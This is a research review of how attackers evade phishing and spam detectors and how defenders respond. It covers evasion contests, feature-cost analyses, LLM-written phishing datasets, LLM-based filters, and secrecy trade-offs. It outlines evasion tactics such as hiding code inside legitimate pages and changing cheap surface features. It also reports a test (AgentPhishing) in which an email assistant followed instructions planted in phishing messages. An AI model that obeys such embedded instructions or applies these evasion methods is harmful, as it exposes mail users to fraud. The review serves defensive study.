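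Yuan and colleagues, who reused the pages, had no access to the detector, so they could not check the inferred tactics by restoring a clear logo and running the detector again. They add that only the attackers could confirm what they intended. The sample also comes from one company and one month, and it leaves out the large majority of pages that were unlike the training data. The counts therefore do not show how common each tactic is among phishing pages in general.

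The study shows that simple changes can make a commercial detector uncertain, but it cannot rule out that some attackers use gradients or surrogate models. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their presentation, where they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

### The 2021 evasion contest

A public contest shows more clearly how people choose an attack, because the organisers recorded every query and several participants explained what they had done. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), by the security company CUJO AI, describes the rules and results. The company provided ten artificial phishing pages and seven models that examined a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. Participants had to change the HTML so that a model gave a probability of phishing below 0.1, without changing how the page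 looked in a browser.

Teams earned one point each time a page got past a model, for a maximum of 70. Each model was harder to deceive than the last because the organisers limited the influence of extreme values in more of its features. Ties went to the team that used fewer queries, and a complete solution needed at least 70.

| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
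| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

The published solutions all did basically the same thing: they hid the original code from the model, surrounded it with harmless material, and had the browser restore the page. The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, used an old and widely available text to make the characters on the page look more natural. The third-place participant went through a public ranking of popular sites until he found a legitimate home page that passed all seven models, then used it to hide the phishing content. CUJO AI's own testers had used extracts from popular sites.

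The third-place solution shows how much public pages help an attacker. Lowd and Meek's query attacks on spam filters had to start from a legitimate message that the filter accepted. An attacker can find a comparable starting page for a web-page filter in a public list of websites. The participant did not need to know which sites were in the training data, because he could tell from the models' outputs which pages they accepted.

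Knowing more about the detector did not guarantee an easier attack. CUJO AI's testers knew something about how the system worked but needed about 5,000 queries, far more than the three leading participants. Lei and colleagues simulated three attackers against Chrome's classifier, and the least informed one got every page through.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winning team, with 320 queries, was the last of the top four to submit its solution, while the third-placed participant was the first. Both relied on their expertise rather than an algorithm that searches for the best change. A criminal might well prefer to send 288 more queries than the winner and finish sooner, at least if the queries do not attract attention.

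Attackers face a harder task against real filters than they did in the contest. The contest models could not use the page's address, reputation or appearance, and the organisers let one participant send more than 110,000 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues contrast this kind of test with Facebook's four-layer spam detection. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from many queries, and the system does not respond immediately. An attacker may not know which layer stopped a message, or whether a learned model was involved. Gao, Samtani and Ampel describe the contest as an annual event, and it ran again in August and September 2022.

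### What a phisher can change, and at what cost

*SpacePhish* examines which attacks are worth a typical phisher's effort. Most phishing attempts fail, and even a visitor who reaches a phishing page may not enter a password, so a phisher who spends weeks studying one detector may earn nothing from it. Many published attacks succeed only with far more knowledge or effort than such a phisher could justify.

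In the paper's notation, x is a website, Fₓ is its list of features and M is the model that judges the list:

x → Fₓ → M(Fₓ)

Phishers control x because they write the page and choose its address, but they would need access to the detector's internal processing to interfere with the later steps. Many experiments nevertheless change the feature list Fₓ directly, which is much easier for a researcher than altering a page but can produce a list that no working page could have. The researchers still consider such experiments useful, because an attacker who had broken into the detector could make the same changes.

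SpacePhish tested 18 detectors, built with different data, features and learning methods, against 12 attacks. The realistic attacks, which required few resources and changed only the website, reduced detection by a statistically significant 3–10%. This effect is much smaller than the near-total failures in many earlier studies, but it is still useful to someone who sends phishing links to millions of people.

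According to the paper, some detectors were "immune" to the most realistic attacks. The statistical test behind this claim gave p = 0.22, meaning that a difference at least as large would occur about 22% of the time if the attack had no effect. The test could have missed a small effect, so the result is compatible with immunity but does not prove it.

*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), an extended version of the study, added 43 ways of changing page addresses and code. It also combined changes to the website with changes to the detector's feature list. One combination reduced the detection rate from 0.95 to 0. An ordinary phisher could not copy that attack, because only someone with access to the detector's internal processing can change the feature list directly.

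Feedback may be a more realistic way to achieve a large effect. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) analysed the HTML features used in *SpacePhish* and designed 14 further ways to change a page's code without affecting how it looked or worked. An algorithm then chose among the changes according to the detector's responses. Montaruli and colleagues report that 30 queries were enough to make the best research detectors almost useless. Their attacker had both feedback and more ways to alter a page, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the queries, but the result does suggest that an attacker without training data can exceed the 3–10% reduction.

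A detector that uses different evidence may be harder to evade. *From ML to LLM* (2024) tested several detectors on pages that a program had altered to evade them. Detection rates dropped for the specialised models, while a detector based on a large language model that can interpret images was more robust. Some pages still evaded it, and many also deceived people.

### The lowest cost of evasion

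Apruzzese and colleagues argued that researchers should pay more attention to what an attack costs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to calculate it. The paper uses a public dataset from 2015 that covers 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. For each site, the dataset gives 30 features but not the page itself. Each feature is −1 if it is typical of phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it is typical of legitimate sites. The verdict f(x) uses the same signs, so −1 means phishing, the opposite of Biggio and colleagues' notation.

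The simulated attacker can only raise feature values, which represents removing signs of phishing. Each change takes a set number of units of effort. One unit represents a change a phisher can make within a day, such as obtaining a free security certificate, and four units represent a change that takes several weeks.

| Type of feature | Examples | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
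| Surface | Links, forms, security certificate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, number of visitors | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The cost C(x → x′) of turning site x into a disguised version x′ is the sum of the costs of all the changes. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost of any version that the detector accepts:

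MEC(x) = min { C(x → x′) : f(x′) = +1 }

For example, a hypothetical detector scores each site as 3 × links + 2 × certificate + 4 × domain age + 2, and accepts it if the score is at least 0. A phishing site initially has −1 for links, 0 for its certificate and −1 for domain age. It scores −5, so the detector rejects it.

| Change | Cost | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from 0 to +1 | 1 | −3 | Phishing |
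| Links from −1 to 0 | 1 | −2 | Phishing |
| Links from −1 to +1 | 2 | 1 | Legitimate |
| Domain age from −1 to 0 | 4 | −1 | Phishing |
| Domain age from −1 to +1 | 8 | 3 | Legitimate |

Neither of the changes that cost 1 is enough, so the minimal evasion cost is 2. The attacker can evade this detector by changing the links and leaving domain age alone, even though domain age has the largest weight.

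Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier and took 300 phishing sites that all four had caught. For each site and classifier, they used a search guaranteed to find the successful disguise with the lowest total cost, up to a limit of 18.

| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Median evasion cost | Share of edits on the three most-changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
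| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient boosting | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

The attacker could disguise all 300 sites within the budget. The median cost of evading the more accurate classifiers was no higher. More than 80% of the edits in the lowest-cost disguises affected three features. For gradient boosting, these were where the page's links led, where its forms sent data and what security certificate it had. All three are surface features that a phisher can change quickly.

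### When a better classifier cannot help

The classifier receives only the 30 values, so if an easy change gives a phishing site exactly the same values as some legitimate shops, every classifier that accepts those shops must also accept the phishing site, however sophisticated it is. The defender would have to block the shops too, add a feature that differs between them and the phishing site, or make the change harder to carry out.

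Allagan and colleagues express the limit mathematically. Let c_min be the lowest cost of any single change, and let α be the share of detected phishing sites that could evade the classifier with one change at that cost. Then

P(MEC ≤ c_min) ≥ α

This follows from the definition, since every site counted in α has an evasion cost of at most c_min. If α is at least one half, the median evasion cost is also at most c_min. The result holds for several classifiers at once if a share of at least α of sites can evade each of them in this way.

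That condition limits what the result proves. With all 30 features, the lowest cost was 1 and α was only 0.31, so the formula guarantees that 31% of the sites could evade detection at a cost of 1. The formula does not determine the median in this case, and the figure of 2 comes from the search on this dataset. With only seven surface features, α rose to 0.62 and the median fell to 1, as the formula requires. A classifier that gave the lowest-cost features no weight would not meet the condition, but ignoring those features would amount to removing them.

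The researchers tested feature removal with a set of eight features that relied mainly on infrastructure but still included the security certificate. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%, and the median effort needed to evade detection stayed at 2. For every classifier, at least 97% of the disguises requiring the least effort began with the certificate, so this one easily changed feature cancelled most of the benefit of the features that were harder to change.

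They then assumed that a phisher could not make infrastructure features look fully legitimate. With the same eight features, between 17% and 19% of the sites could no longer evade the three classifiers based on decision trees, but every site could still evade logistic regression. The choice of classifier therefore mattered once the defender had blocked enough of the easy ways to evade detection, even though it made no difference to the median when all 30 features were available.

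The attacker in this threat model has no training data, detector parameters or scores, but knows which features the detector uses and roughly how hard each one is to change. Researchers have published many such features, so an outsider can often guess them. With this knowledge, the attacker doesn't need legitimate samples, because the sign of each feature's value shows which direction looks legitimate. The search for the easiest disguise also assumes unlimited access to the detector's verdicts. Limiting the attacker to 50 queries raised the share of sites that could withstand an attack with a budget of 2 by at most 8 percentage points.

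Allagan and colleagues changed pages' feature values, which *SpacePhish* calls Fₓ, without checking whether a phisher could build a real page x with those values. One edit to a real page may affect several features, and redirecting a form could stop it from collecting passwords. The researchers call their estimate conservative because their attacker cannot add harmless material, whereas the contest participants did. But they also treat every feature as separately adjustable, which may make evasion look easier than it is.

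The costs are also judgements about time, not measured prices. Doubling the cost of surface changes doubled the median to 4, although the same three features remained the most useful to the attacker. Allagan and colleagues based their scale on work by Oest and colleagues, citing a median campaign length of less than 21 hours. In a campaign that short, a phisher cannot wait weeks for a domain to look established. But Oest and colleagues also found campaigns that deceived tens of thousands of people and lasted up to nine months, long enough to make the slower changes as well.

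## Messages written by language models: can generated text replace real samples?

An outsider can collect thousands of phishing pages, but legitimate mail (ham) is kept in private mailboxes. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write prose, can generate any number of messages that resemble ham. An attacker could train a surrogate model on these messages instead of the real mail they cannot see. They could also send phishing messages written this way, hoping that a filter trained on clumsier phishing will let them through.

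Generated messages that get past a filter may still be poor training data for a surrogate, a model trained to imitate that filter. A message may get past the filter even if it looks nothing like the mail the filter learned from. A surrogate's training messages need to be convincing and also match real mail in how often words and other features occur, because the filter's weights depend on those frequencies.

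### Mail from companies that do not exist

Pajola and colleagues had found in cross-dataset tests that detectors trained on old mail generalise poorly. They wanted recent messages that they could publish without exposing anyone's inbox, so in 2025 they used GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, to generate 250 fictional companies in the UK and the US, 60 in Italy and 50 in Germany. They then used it to generate five employees for each company, and five legitimate and five phishing messages to each employee. This should have produced 18,000 messages, but some of the output was unusable, so the finished dataset, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616. Of these, 69% are in English, 16% in Italian and 14% in German.

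In one generated example, an employee of an automation company in Modena receives a message in English requesting a video call about supply delays and another in Italian urging him to verify his company login. Each message has a subject and text, with placeholders instead of links. The messages are labeled according to what the model was asked to write, so nobody has to correct careless reports from users.

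Pajola and colleagues tested their detectors on the 11,502 English messages, of which 5,996 are phishing. As a baseline, a filter that flagged every message would have an F1-score of 0.69.

| Detector | F1-score on E-PhishLLM |
|---|---|
| Flags every message | 0.69 |
| Six detectors, each trained on one older dataset | 0 to 0.73 |
| The same six, trained on all eight older datasets | No higher than 0.75 |
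| 14 general language models, not trained for the task | About 0.70 to 0.95 |

The trained detectors were at best slightly better than a filter that flags everything. Those trained on the Chataut collection scored highest overall, between 0.69 and 0.71, but they probably flagged nearly every message, as DistilBERT trained on that collection had done with the older datasets. The low scores show that E-PhishLLM differs from the old collections, but not that it resembles current mail.

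Twelve of the 14 language models tested as detectors scored at least 0.8, and the best, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached about 0.95. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the messages, was also one of the detectors. A model asked to write phishing may rely on the same textbook idea of phishing that other models use to recognise it. If so, language models would detect these messages more easily than those written by a criminal with different ideas.

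Thirty people also rated phishing messages for how convincing, well written and realistic they seemed, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). E-PhishLLM averaged 3.41, Nazario 2.65, SpamAssassin 1.57 and Enron 1.45. The sample contained 50 messages from each collection, and three people rated each message. Much of the harmful mail in SpamAssassin and Enron is old advertising, so the low ratings are unsurprising. The participants rated no legitimate messages, which are the half of the data that attackers lack, so we don't know whether the generated ham would pass for real office mail.

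### Rewritten messages and matched pairs

Two later datasets start from existing messages. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* describes one of them, PhishFuzzer, which its creators first released in November 2025 and later revised. They took 3,300 real messages, 300 donated from private and company inboxes and the rest from public collections, and used a language model to write six versions of each. The versions come in three lengths and mention either well-known or invented organisations.

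Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, published *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* in September 2026. They worked with ChatGPT 5.2 on one pair of messages at a time, one legitimate and one phishing, both on the same subject, and revised each pair by hand. They discarded 23 of the 169 candidates, mostly because flaws in their construction made the right answer unclear.

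| | E-PhishLLM | PhishFuzzer | NEST-Phish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated messages | 16,616 | 19,800 | 146 |
| Starting point | Invented companies and employees | 3,300 real messages | 40 earlier synthetic messages, some based on Enron mail |
| Classes | Phishing, legitimate | Phishing, spam, legitimate | Phishing, legitimate |
| Links and attachments | Placeholders for links | Largely invented | Invented |
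| Human checks | 30 people rated a sample of the phishing | Two experts labelled 99 real messages and checked invented details | Team review, then 30 people classified every message |

PhishFuzzer stays closer to real mail, but it also inherits the faults of its sources. One message in the Nazario phishing collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and all six rewritten versions counted as phishing too until the creators corrected the label. Rewriting also modernises an old message's style more than its content, since each version has to keep the original's purpose.

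The creators wanted links and attachment names for every message, but the public collections often lacked them, so a language model generated the missing ones. The model was allowed to use real company domains in spam and legitimate mail, but only invented or deceptive ones in phishing. A filter trained on this data could learn that rule and do well without learning how real phishers choose their domains.

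In the NEST-Phish study, 30 paid participants had an overall accuracy of 82.1%, recognising 88.8% of the legitimate messages but only 74.7% of the phishing. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 96.5% when tested on messages held back from its training. It may have picked up real signs of phishing that people missed, or patterns left by the model that wrote the messages. The Sandia researchers acknowledge that generation can leave such patterns even after careful editing, and they do not present their dataset as a replacement for real company mail.

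### Frequencies, headers and sender history

A dataset can misrepresent a real inbox even if every message in it is believable. In NEST-Phish, 43 of the 69 phishing messages (62.3%) use urgent language, compared with 8 of the 77 legitimate ones (10.4%). A naive Bayes filter would give urgency a weight of log (0.623 / 0.104), or about 1.8. If 30% of the legitimate mail at a real company were urgent and the phishing share stayed the same, the weight would be only about 0.7. The dataset's designers influenced the shares in NEST-Phish, which were not measured in a working office.

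Invented names cause a similar problem. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh generated about 18,000 phishing messages from the public posts of 200 Instagram users, but sent none of them. Each message contained 17 to 50 names and similar details. Most were invented, and typically only one or two came from the user's posts. A surrogate trained on generated ham with similar inventions would learn to treat the made-up colleagues and projects as signs of legitimate mail. The target filter has never seen those names, so adding them to a message would not help it get through.

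Generated phishing may not be representative of real phishing either. The messages in the Instagram study were much more personalised than about 4,000 real phishing messages reported to APWG. A surrogate trained on the generated messages might therefore give personal details much more weight as a sign of phishing than a filter trained on the reported messages would.

A language model can invent a sender's address, but it has no data on which servers a real sender uses, whether the message would pass the checks on those servers, or whether the sender has written to the recipient before. These facts come from past traffic, and a filter may give them more weight than the text. Criminals who use stolen mail to write replies have an advantage because they can continue a real conversation.

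### How to test whether generated mail matches real mail

Researchers can test for a match by mixing equal numbers of real and generated ham and training a classifier to tell them apart. If p(x) is the probability of message x in the real mail and q(x) its probability in the generated mail, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

½ + ¼ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible messages. If the two kinds of mail have the same distribution, the sum is zero and the classifier can only guess. If they have no message in common, the sum is 2 and the accuracy is 100%. The formula also works for a single feature. For example, if a word occurs in 10% of the real messages and 40% of the generated ones, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3, and a classifier that looks only for this word is right 65% of the time, even if every message containing the word reads naturally.

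*David versus Goliath* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2024) examined the related question of whether machine learning can recognise phishing written by a language model. In any such test, a classifier's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

The most important comparison for an attacker is between a surrogate trained on the target's own mail and one trained on substitute mail. None of the three datasets comes with such a test, which is also missing for public collections. The PhishFuzzer experiments instead compared models' accuracy on real and rewritten messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was up to two percentage points more accurate on the rewritten messages, while the older Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on them. Because the effect of rewriting differed between models, a result on generated mail can't simply stand in for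 a result on real mail.

### Sixty-three messages to Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, sent 63 phishing messages written by GPT-4o to Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts to test the providers' filters. According to Teesside University's summary of the study, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%.

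The study also included legitimate messages written by the same kind of model. Outlook delivered all of them, but Yahoo marked between 58% and 66% as spam. This makes Yahoo's success against the phishing messages look much less impressive, because its filter seems to have reacted largely to something both groups shared, such as how they were sent or their writing style, and only partly to signs of phishing.

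Sixty-three messages is also a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all generated phishing, the 86% for Gmail would be compatible with a true rate between about 75% and 92%. They were not, since one group of researchers made them all with one model. The university's own summary warns that the results may not apply to other providers or models.

The three researchers proposed recognising generated phishing by stylistic measures such as the number of commands and sentence complexity. Their best classifier was 96% accurate. The Yahoo result shows the danger of a filter that treats all generated text as suspicious, because many people now use the same models to write ordinary mail. A style-based filter therefore has to recognise signs of phishing as well as signs that a language model wrote the message.

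### Was it the wording?

A message may pass because it reads well, because it has no suspicious link, or because it comes from an account without a bad record, so the 86% doesn't measure how much the language model helped. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to send ordinary and generated phishing from the same accounts, with the same links, and compare the delivery rates. If 80% of the ordinary phishing reached Gmail's inbox, for example, the wording would account for 6 of the 86 percentage points. Researchers could then repeat the test with a different sender or link.

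Afane, Wei and colleagues came closer to this comparison in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024). They had language models rephrase messages from the Nazario collection, then tested both versions on Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and several research classifiers. Detection rates were substantially lower for the rephrased messages. Comparing two versions of the same message is a better control, and the result suggests that wording affects detection.

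This result does not show that a language model was necessary. The Nazario messages have been public for years, and filters may recognise some of them from earlier copies. Any thorough rewrite, even by a person, would remove that advantage. A fairer test would use phishing messages whose original and rewritten versions were both new to every filter.

Eskandarian and colleagues cite a detector trained only on classic phishing and legitimate mail that still achieved an F1-score of 0.91 on 333 generated messages aimed at particular people. Together with the low scores on E-PhishLLM, this result suggests that detection performance depends heavily on the detector and the choice of generated messages.

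### Larger studies of generated phishing

The largest studies from 2025 and 2026 do not repeat the trial on live providers. In one, researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago examined unwanted and malicious mail that the security company Barracuda had collected between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained detectors of generated text by assuming that people had written the mail sent before ChatGPT's release. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that, by April 2025, models had written an estimated 51% of the spam but only 14% of the messages in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier.

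These figures show that attackers use language models, but not that the models help them evade filters. Barracuda could include a message only after somebody or something had identified it as unwanted, so the generated half of the spam excludes messages that went unrecognised. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used the models to correct errors, not to change their strategy, and that this made spam harder to detect.

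Attackers also used language models to write several versions of the same message. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers try different versions to see which works best. If attackers can see which version arrives, they have the query access that the 2004 and 2005 experiments relied on, and a program now writes the variations for them.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a 2026 experiment with 7,700 participants, in which researchers collected information about each person from the web and used it to generate a personal message. These messages almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. Generic messages written by people and by language models did about equally well, so the gain apparently came from information about the recipient, not from more fluent writing. The study measured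 clicks, not filter performance, but it supports Graham's old point that personal knowledge is valuable. Much of what he thought spammers could not know is now available through a web search.

### Filters that never trained on a mail collection

A general language model can also act as the filter, as in the tests on E-PhishLLM. It follows the operator's written instructions and needs no labelled examples, so there is no training set of the provider's spam and ham for an attacker to imitate.

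Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, cite an accuracy of 99.7% for ChatSpamDetector, which gives GPT-4 the headers and text of a message. But they warn that sending all of an organisation's mail to a commercial model is too expensive and may conflict with good privacy practice. An organisation could run a smaller model on its own computers, but the smaller model's results might be much worse.

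Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*. Without special training, the models caught 6, 8 and 16 of 20 phishing messages. A trained version of BERT, an older model, was 98.55% accurate on messages held back from its training data. But all of BERT's phishing messages came from Nazario and all of its ham came from Enron, so it could have learned to tell the two collections apart by their age alone.

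The PhishFuzzer tests used larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1-score of 0.939 for phishing when it saw only the subject and text, and 0.958 when it also saw the sender, links and attachment names. Qwen-2.5-72B improved from 0.893 to 0.917. Both were poor at separating spam from legitimate mail, a distinction that depends partly on whether the recipient wants messages such as conference invitations.

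Gemini did about equally well on the public and private messages when it saw only the text, but Qwen did clearly worse on the private ones. The researchers take this as a sign that Qwen had learned from the public collections before the test. That would confirm a suspicion about language models' earlier high scores on old mail. But the private phishing included messages from company awareness campaigns, which may have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

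### Renting the same model

An attacker who knows which model a filter uses may be able to rent it or, if its developer has published it, run a private copy. As with Chrome's phishing classifier, the attacker can then test messages without the training data, but the model is only one part of the filter. The verdict can be written as

verdict = M(x, c, z)

Here M is the model, x is the message text, c is the operator's instructions, and z is everything else the filter supplies, such as links and the sender's history. The attacker has M and x but must guess c and z.

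A filter's verdicts can depend heavily on the instructions its operator gives the language model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested models that handle email on a user's behalf and decide whether a message is phishing. With some instructions, they failed in more than 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for harmful instructions, so this is a worst case rather than a typical failure rate. But it shows that a message that gets past a model with the attacker's instructions may be caught by the same model with the operator's.

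In the PhishFuzzer results, Qwen classified 1,190 phishing messages as legitimate when it saw only the subject and text, but 882 when it also saw the sender, links and attachments. At least 308 of the 1,190 messages (26%) were therefore no longer classified as legitimate with the added details. An attacker who tested only the text on a rented copy of the model would have wrongly expected them to pass. The size of the effect on real mail is uncertain, because the links and senders were largely invented.

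Rewording a message can also change a general model's verdict. The researchers tested each original message along with six reworded versions. With the additional information, Qwen classified all seven versions correctly for 55.3% of the originals and all seven wrongly for 17.4%. The result depended on the version for the remaining 27.3%, compared with 22.2% for Gemini. Most of this variation probably involves the blurred line between spam and legitimate mail, so the figures do not mean that a quarter of all phishing can get through after a few attempts.

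*AgentPhishing* (2026), a test published in October, gives the most direct evidence that an attacker can exploit such weaknesses. After the attacker adapted its messages to the model it was targeting, the detection rate of an email assistant based on GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 45.5%. The assistant also followed the instructions in the phishing messages in 9.1% of cases, up from none. These percentages correspond to 5 and 1 out of 11, so the test may have used very few messages.

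The experiment shows what an attacker can gain from adapting to the target itself. An attacker with a rented copy would have to adapt messages to the copy and hope they also work on a filter with unknown instructions and additional evidence. Researchers could test this by preparing messages against a model with one set of instructions and sending them to the same model with another. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a working mail filter or documented criminals using a rented model in this way. Criminals who rent a model also have to show their phishing to the company that runs it, which may notice and close their account. They can avoid this by using a published model, but it will help them only if the filter uses that model or one that makes similar mistakes.

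## Secrecy, sharing and the design of defences

The operator of a mail filter has to decide who may see the users' mail, the trained model and the filter's verdicts. Restricting access makes attacks harder, but it also shuts out researchers who could find weaknesses and smaller organisations that need examples to train their own filters. The operator can set different rules for each. In 2019, the security company Barracuda published the features and learning methods of two of its mail detectors, along with ways to evade them, but let only authorised staff see its customers' mail.

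Companies do not seem to make these decisions mainly for security reasons. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders more or less access than other respondents did.

### Secrecy as delay

Secrecy makes an attack slower and less reliable. When Google's researchers replaced their published file-type model with a private one, a small attack succeeded much less often. Secrecy also protects the people whose mail trained the filter. Grosse and colleagues describe membership inference, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular example, which for a mail filter could be a private message, was in its training data.

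The opposing argument comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to learned models. They call security that depends on the attacker's ignorance ineffective, and recommend studying an attacker with perfect knowledge as the worst case. They support the first claim with only one reference to earlier work, but it fits the history of Chrome's classifier, where researchers recovered most of the features Google had tried to hide.

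A filter has no small secret that its owner can quickly replace, as a cipher's owner can replace a leaked key. If an attacker learns which words are typical of a hospital's legitimate mail, those words will stay typical for years. Secret training data may also be less secret than the owner thinks. Of Grosse and colleagues' respondents who kept their training data closed, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, which an attacker could also search.

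Both sides can agree that secrets eventually leak, but they disagree about whether such secrets are worth keeping. The answer depends on how long the defender needs the secret to last. A cipher that can be broken in a week is useless for a letter that must stay private for ten years. Many phishing campaigns, however, end within a day, so a secret that holds for a week can outlast the campaign.

Delay is worth more if the filter changes often. Suppose an attacker needs T days to find a way past the filter, and the operator changes the filter every R days in a way that makes the attacker start again. The attack then works for this share of the time:

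(R − T) / R if T is less than R, and otherwise 0

| Time needed to find an attack | Filter changes every 30 days | Filter changes every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 86% |
| 5 days | 83% | 29% |
| 10 days | 67% | 0% |

If secrecy lengthens an attacker's search from one day to five, it helps little against a filter that changes monthly but a great deal against one that changes weekly. This assumes that every change makes what the attacker has learned useless, which even Proofpoint's frequent updates may not have done. If an attack still works after the updates, the attacker has to search only once.

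An operator can design a filter to withstand disclosure and still keep it private, so the arguments for secrecy and for robust design often lead to the same decision. They conflict when an operator relies on secrecy instead of making the filter robust. That operator may never find out how easily someone who knows the model could evade it, and outside researchers cannot tell them.

### Restrictions and their costs

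| Measure | What the attacker loses | What users may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding scores | Exact feedback on each change to a message | An explanation of why the filter blocked something |
| Limiting test accounts and repeated messages | Queries | Easy sign-up, and prompt delivery from new senders |
| Retraining often | The lasting value of a word list or surrogate | Stability, if an update introduces errors |
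| Adapting the filter to recipients | One attack that works on everybody | Privacy, since the filter has to analyse their past mail |
| Using sender history | The ability to pass as a known sender through wording alone | Mail from colleagues who use an unfamiliar address |

Withholding scores, as Proofpoint's customers could do by removing a header, leaves the attacker with only a yes-or-no verdict. Withholding scores matters most where outsiders can read a system's outputs but cannot submit their own inputs. About 9% of respondents to a survey by Grosse and colleagues had systems like this, and hiding the outputs would remove the attacker's only source of feedback.

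An operator can also hide the verdict from the sender. Barracuda's BEC-Guard, which looks for messages impersonating a company's employees, lets the mail server accept messages and then moves any it flags to a quarantine folder in the recipient's mailbox. The sender gets no rejection notice, so an honest sender doesn't learn that a legitimate message was quarantined. The recipient can still find the message, so an attacker who owns a mailbox behind the filter can learn the verdict by looking in the folder.

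Limiting the queries each account can make works only if accounts are expensive. Lowd and Meek's quicker search needed 3,083 test messages against a naive Bayes filter. Under a hypothetical limit of 30 messages a day from unknown senders to each new account, the search would take 103 days with one account but only one day with 103 accounts. The same limit would annoy a customer who opened an account to collect orders for a new shop. A strict limit would still stop many published attacks. Grosse and colleagues found only five papers in which copying a model took fewer than 100 queries, while about 29% of their respondents allowed at least 100.

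Frequent retraining needs recent, correctly labelled mail. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a test in which filters received the correct label for a message only after several hundred more messages had arrived, as happens when people read their mail in batches. With a few exceptions, the filters did worse than when they received each label immediately.

*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) explains how Barracuda retrained its detector, BEC-Guard. An early version looked for words on a list that staff had to update every day, so Barracuda replaced it with a classifier that learned from examples. Customers report missed attacks and false alarms, and staff check each report before adding it to the training data, partly in case an attacker has planted it. The new version still missed a request for gift cards because no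 attack in its training data had asked for them. Retraining can correct such a mistake, but only after someone has received the message and reported it.

Staff may be able to find the most damaging planted examples automatically. Frederickson and colleagues repeated a known poisoning attack on three datasets, one of them made from spam and ham. The attack produced examples so unlike the real ones that a simple check for unusual data could find them. They then gave the attacker a more cautious goal:

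W′ = W − φ · Λ

W is the damage a planted example does, Λ measures how unusual it looks, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about being caught. With a higher φ, the attacker does less damage, but the examples are more likely to stay in the training data. To calculate Λ, the attacker needs to know what ordinary examples look like. Keeping mail private therefore gives some protection against poisoning too, although a spammer who attaches false labels to ordinary spam doesn't need to calculate Λ.

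### Evidence that wording cannot supply

BEC-Guard is an example of a filter adapted to its recipients. Barracuda trains its classifiers on mail from all customers, but calculates some features separately for each organisation, such as how often a sender's name has appeared with a particular address. In an organisation with about 44,000 mailboxes, 82% of the people had sent mail from only one address in three months. An outsider who puts an employee's name on a new address cannot also give that address a history of correspondence with the employee's colleagues.

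An unfamiliar address alone is weak evidence, because employees also write from private accounts and old university addresses. BEC-Guard therefore also checks a message's text and links, but only if the sender looks suspicious. The last column below applies BEC-Guard's error rates to a company of 10,000 people who each receive 100 messages a day.

| Evidence used | Precision | Recall | False alarms per day |
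|---|---|---|---|
| Sender information alone | 11.7% | 100% | About 160 |
| Sender information, then text or links | 98.2% | 96.9% | About 0.2 |

The recall figures count only attacks that the researchers found themselves, by searching for the same kind of impersonation that the detector looks for. Cidon and colleagues also examined five organisations that had reported at least one missed attack. In the month of the report, BEC-Guard caught 60 attacks there and customers reported five that it missed. Two of the missed attacks impersonated people outside the organisation, whom this version of BEC-Guard did not cover.

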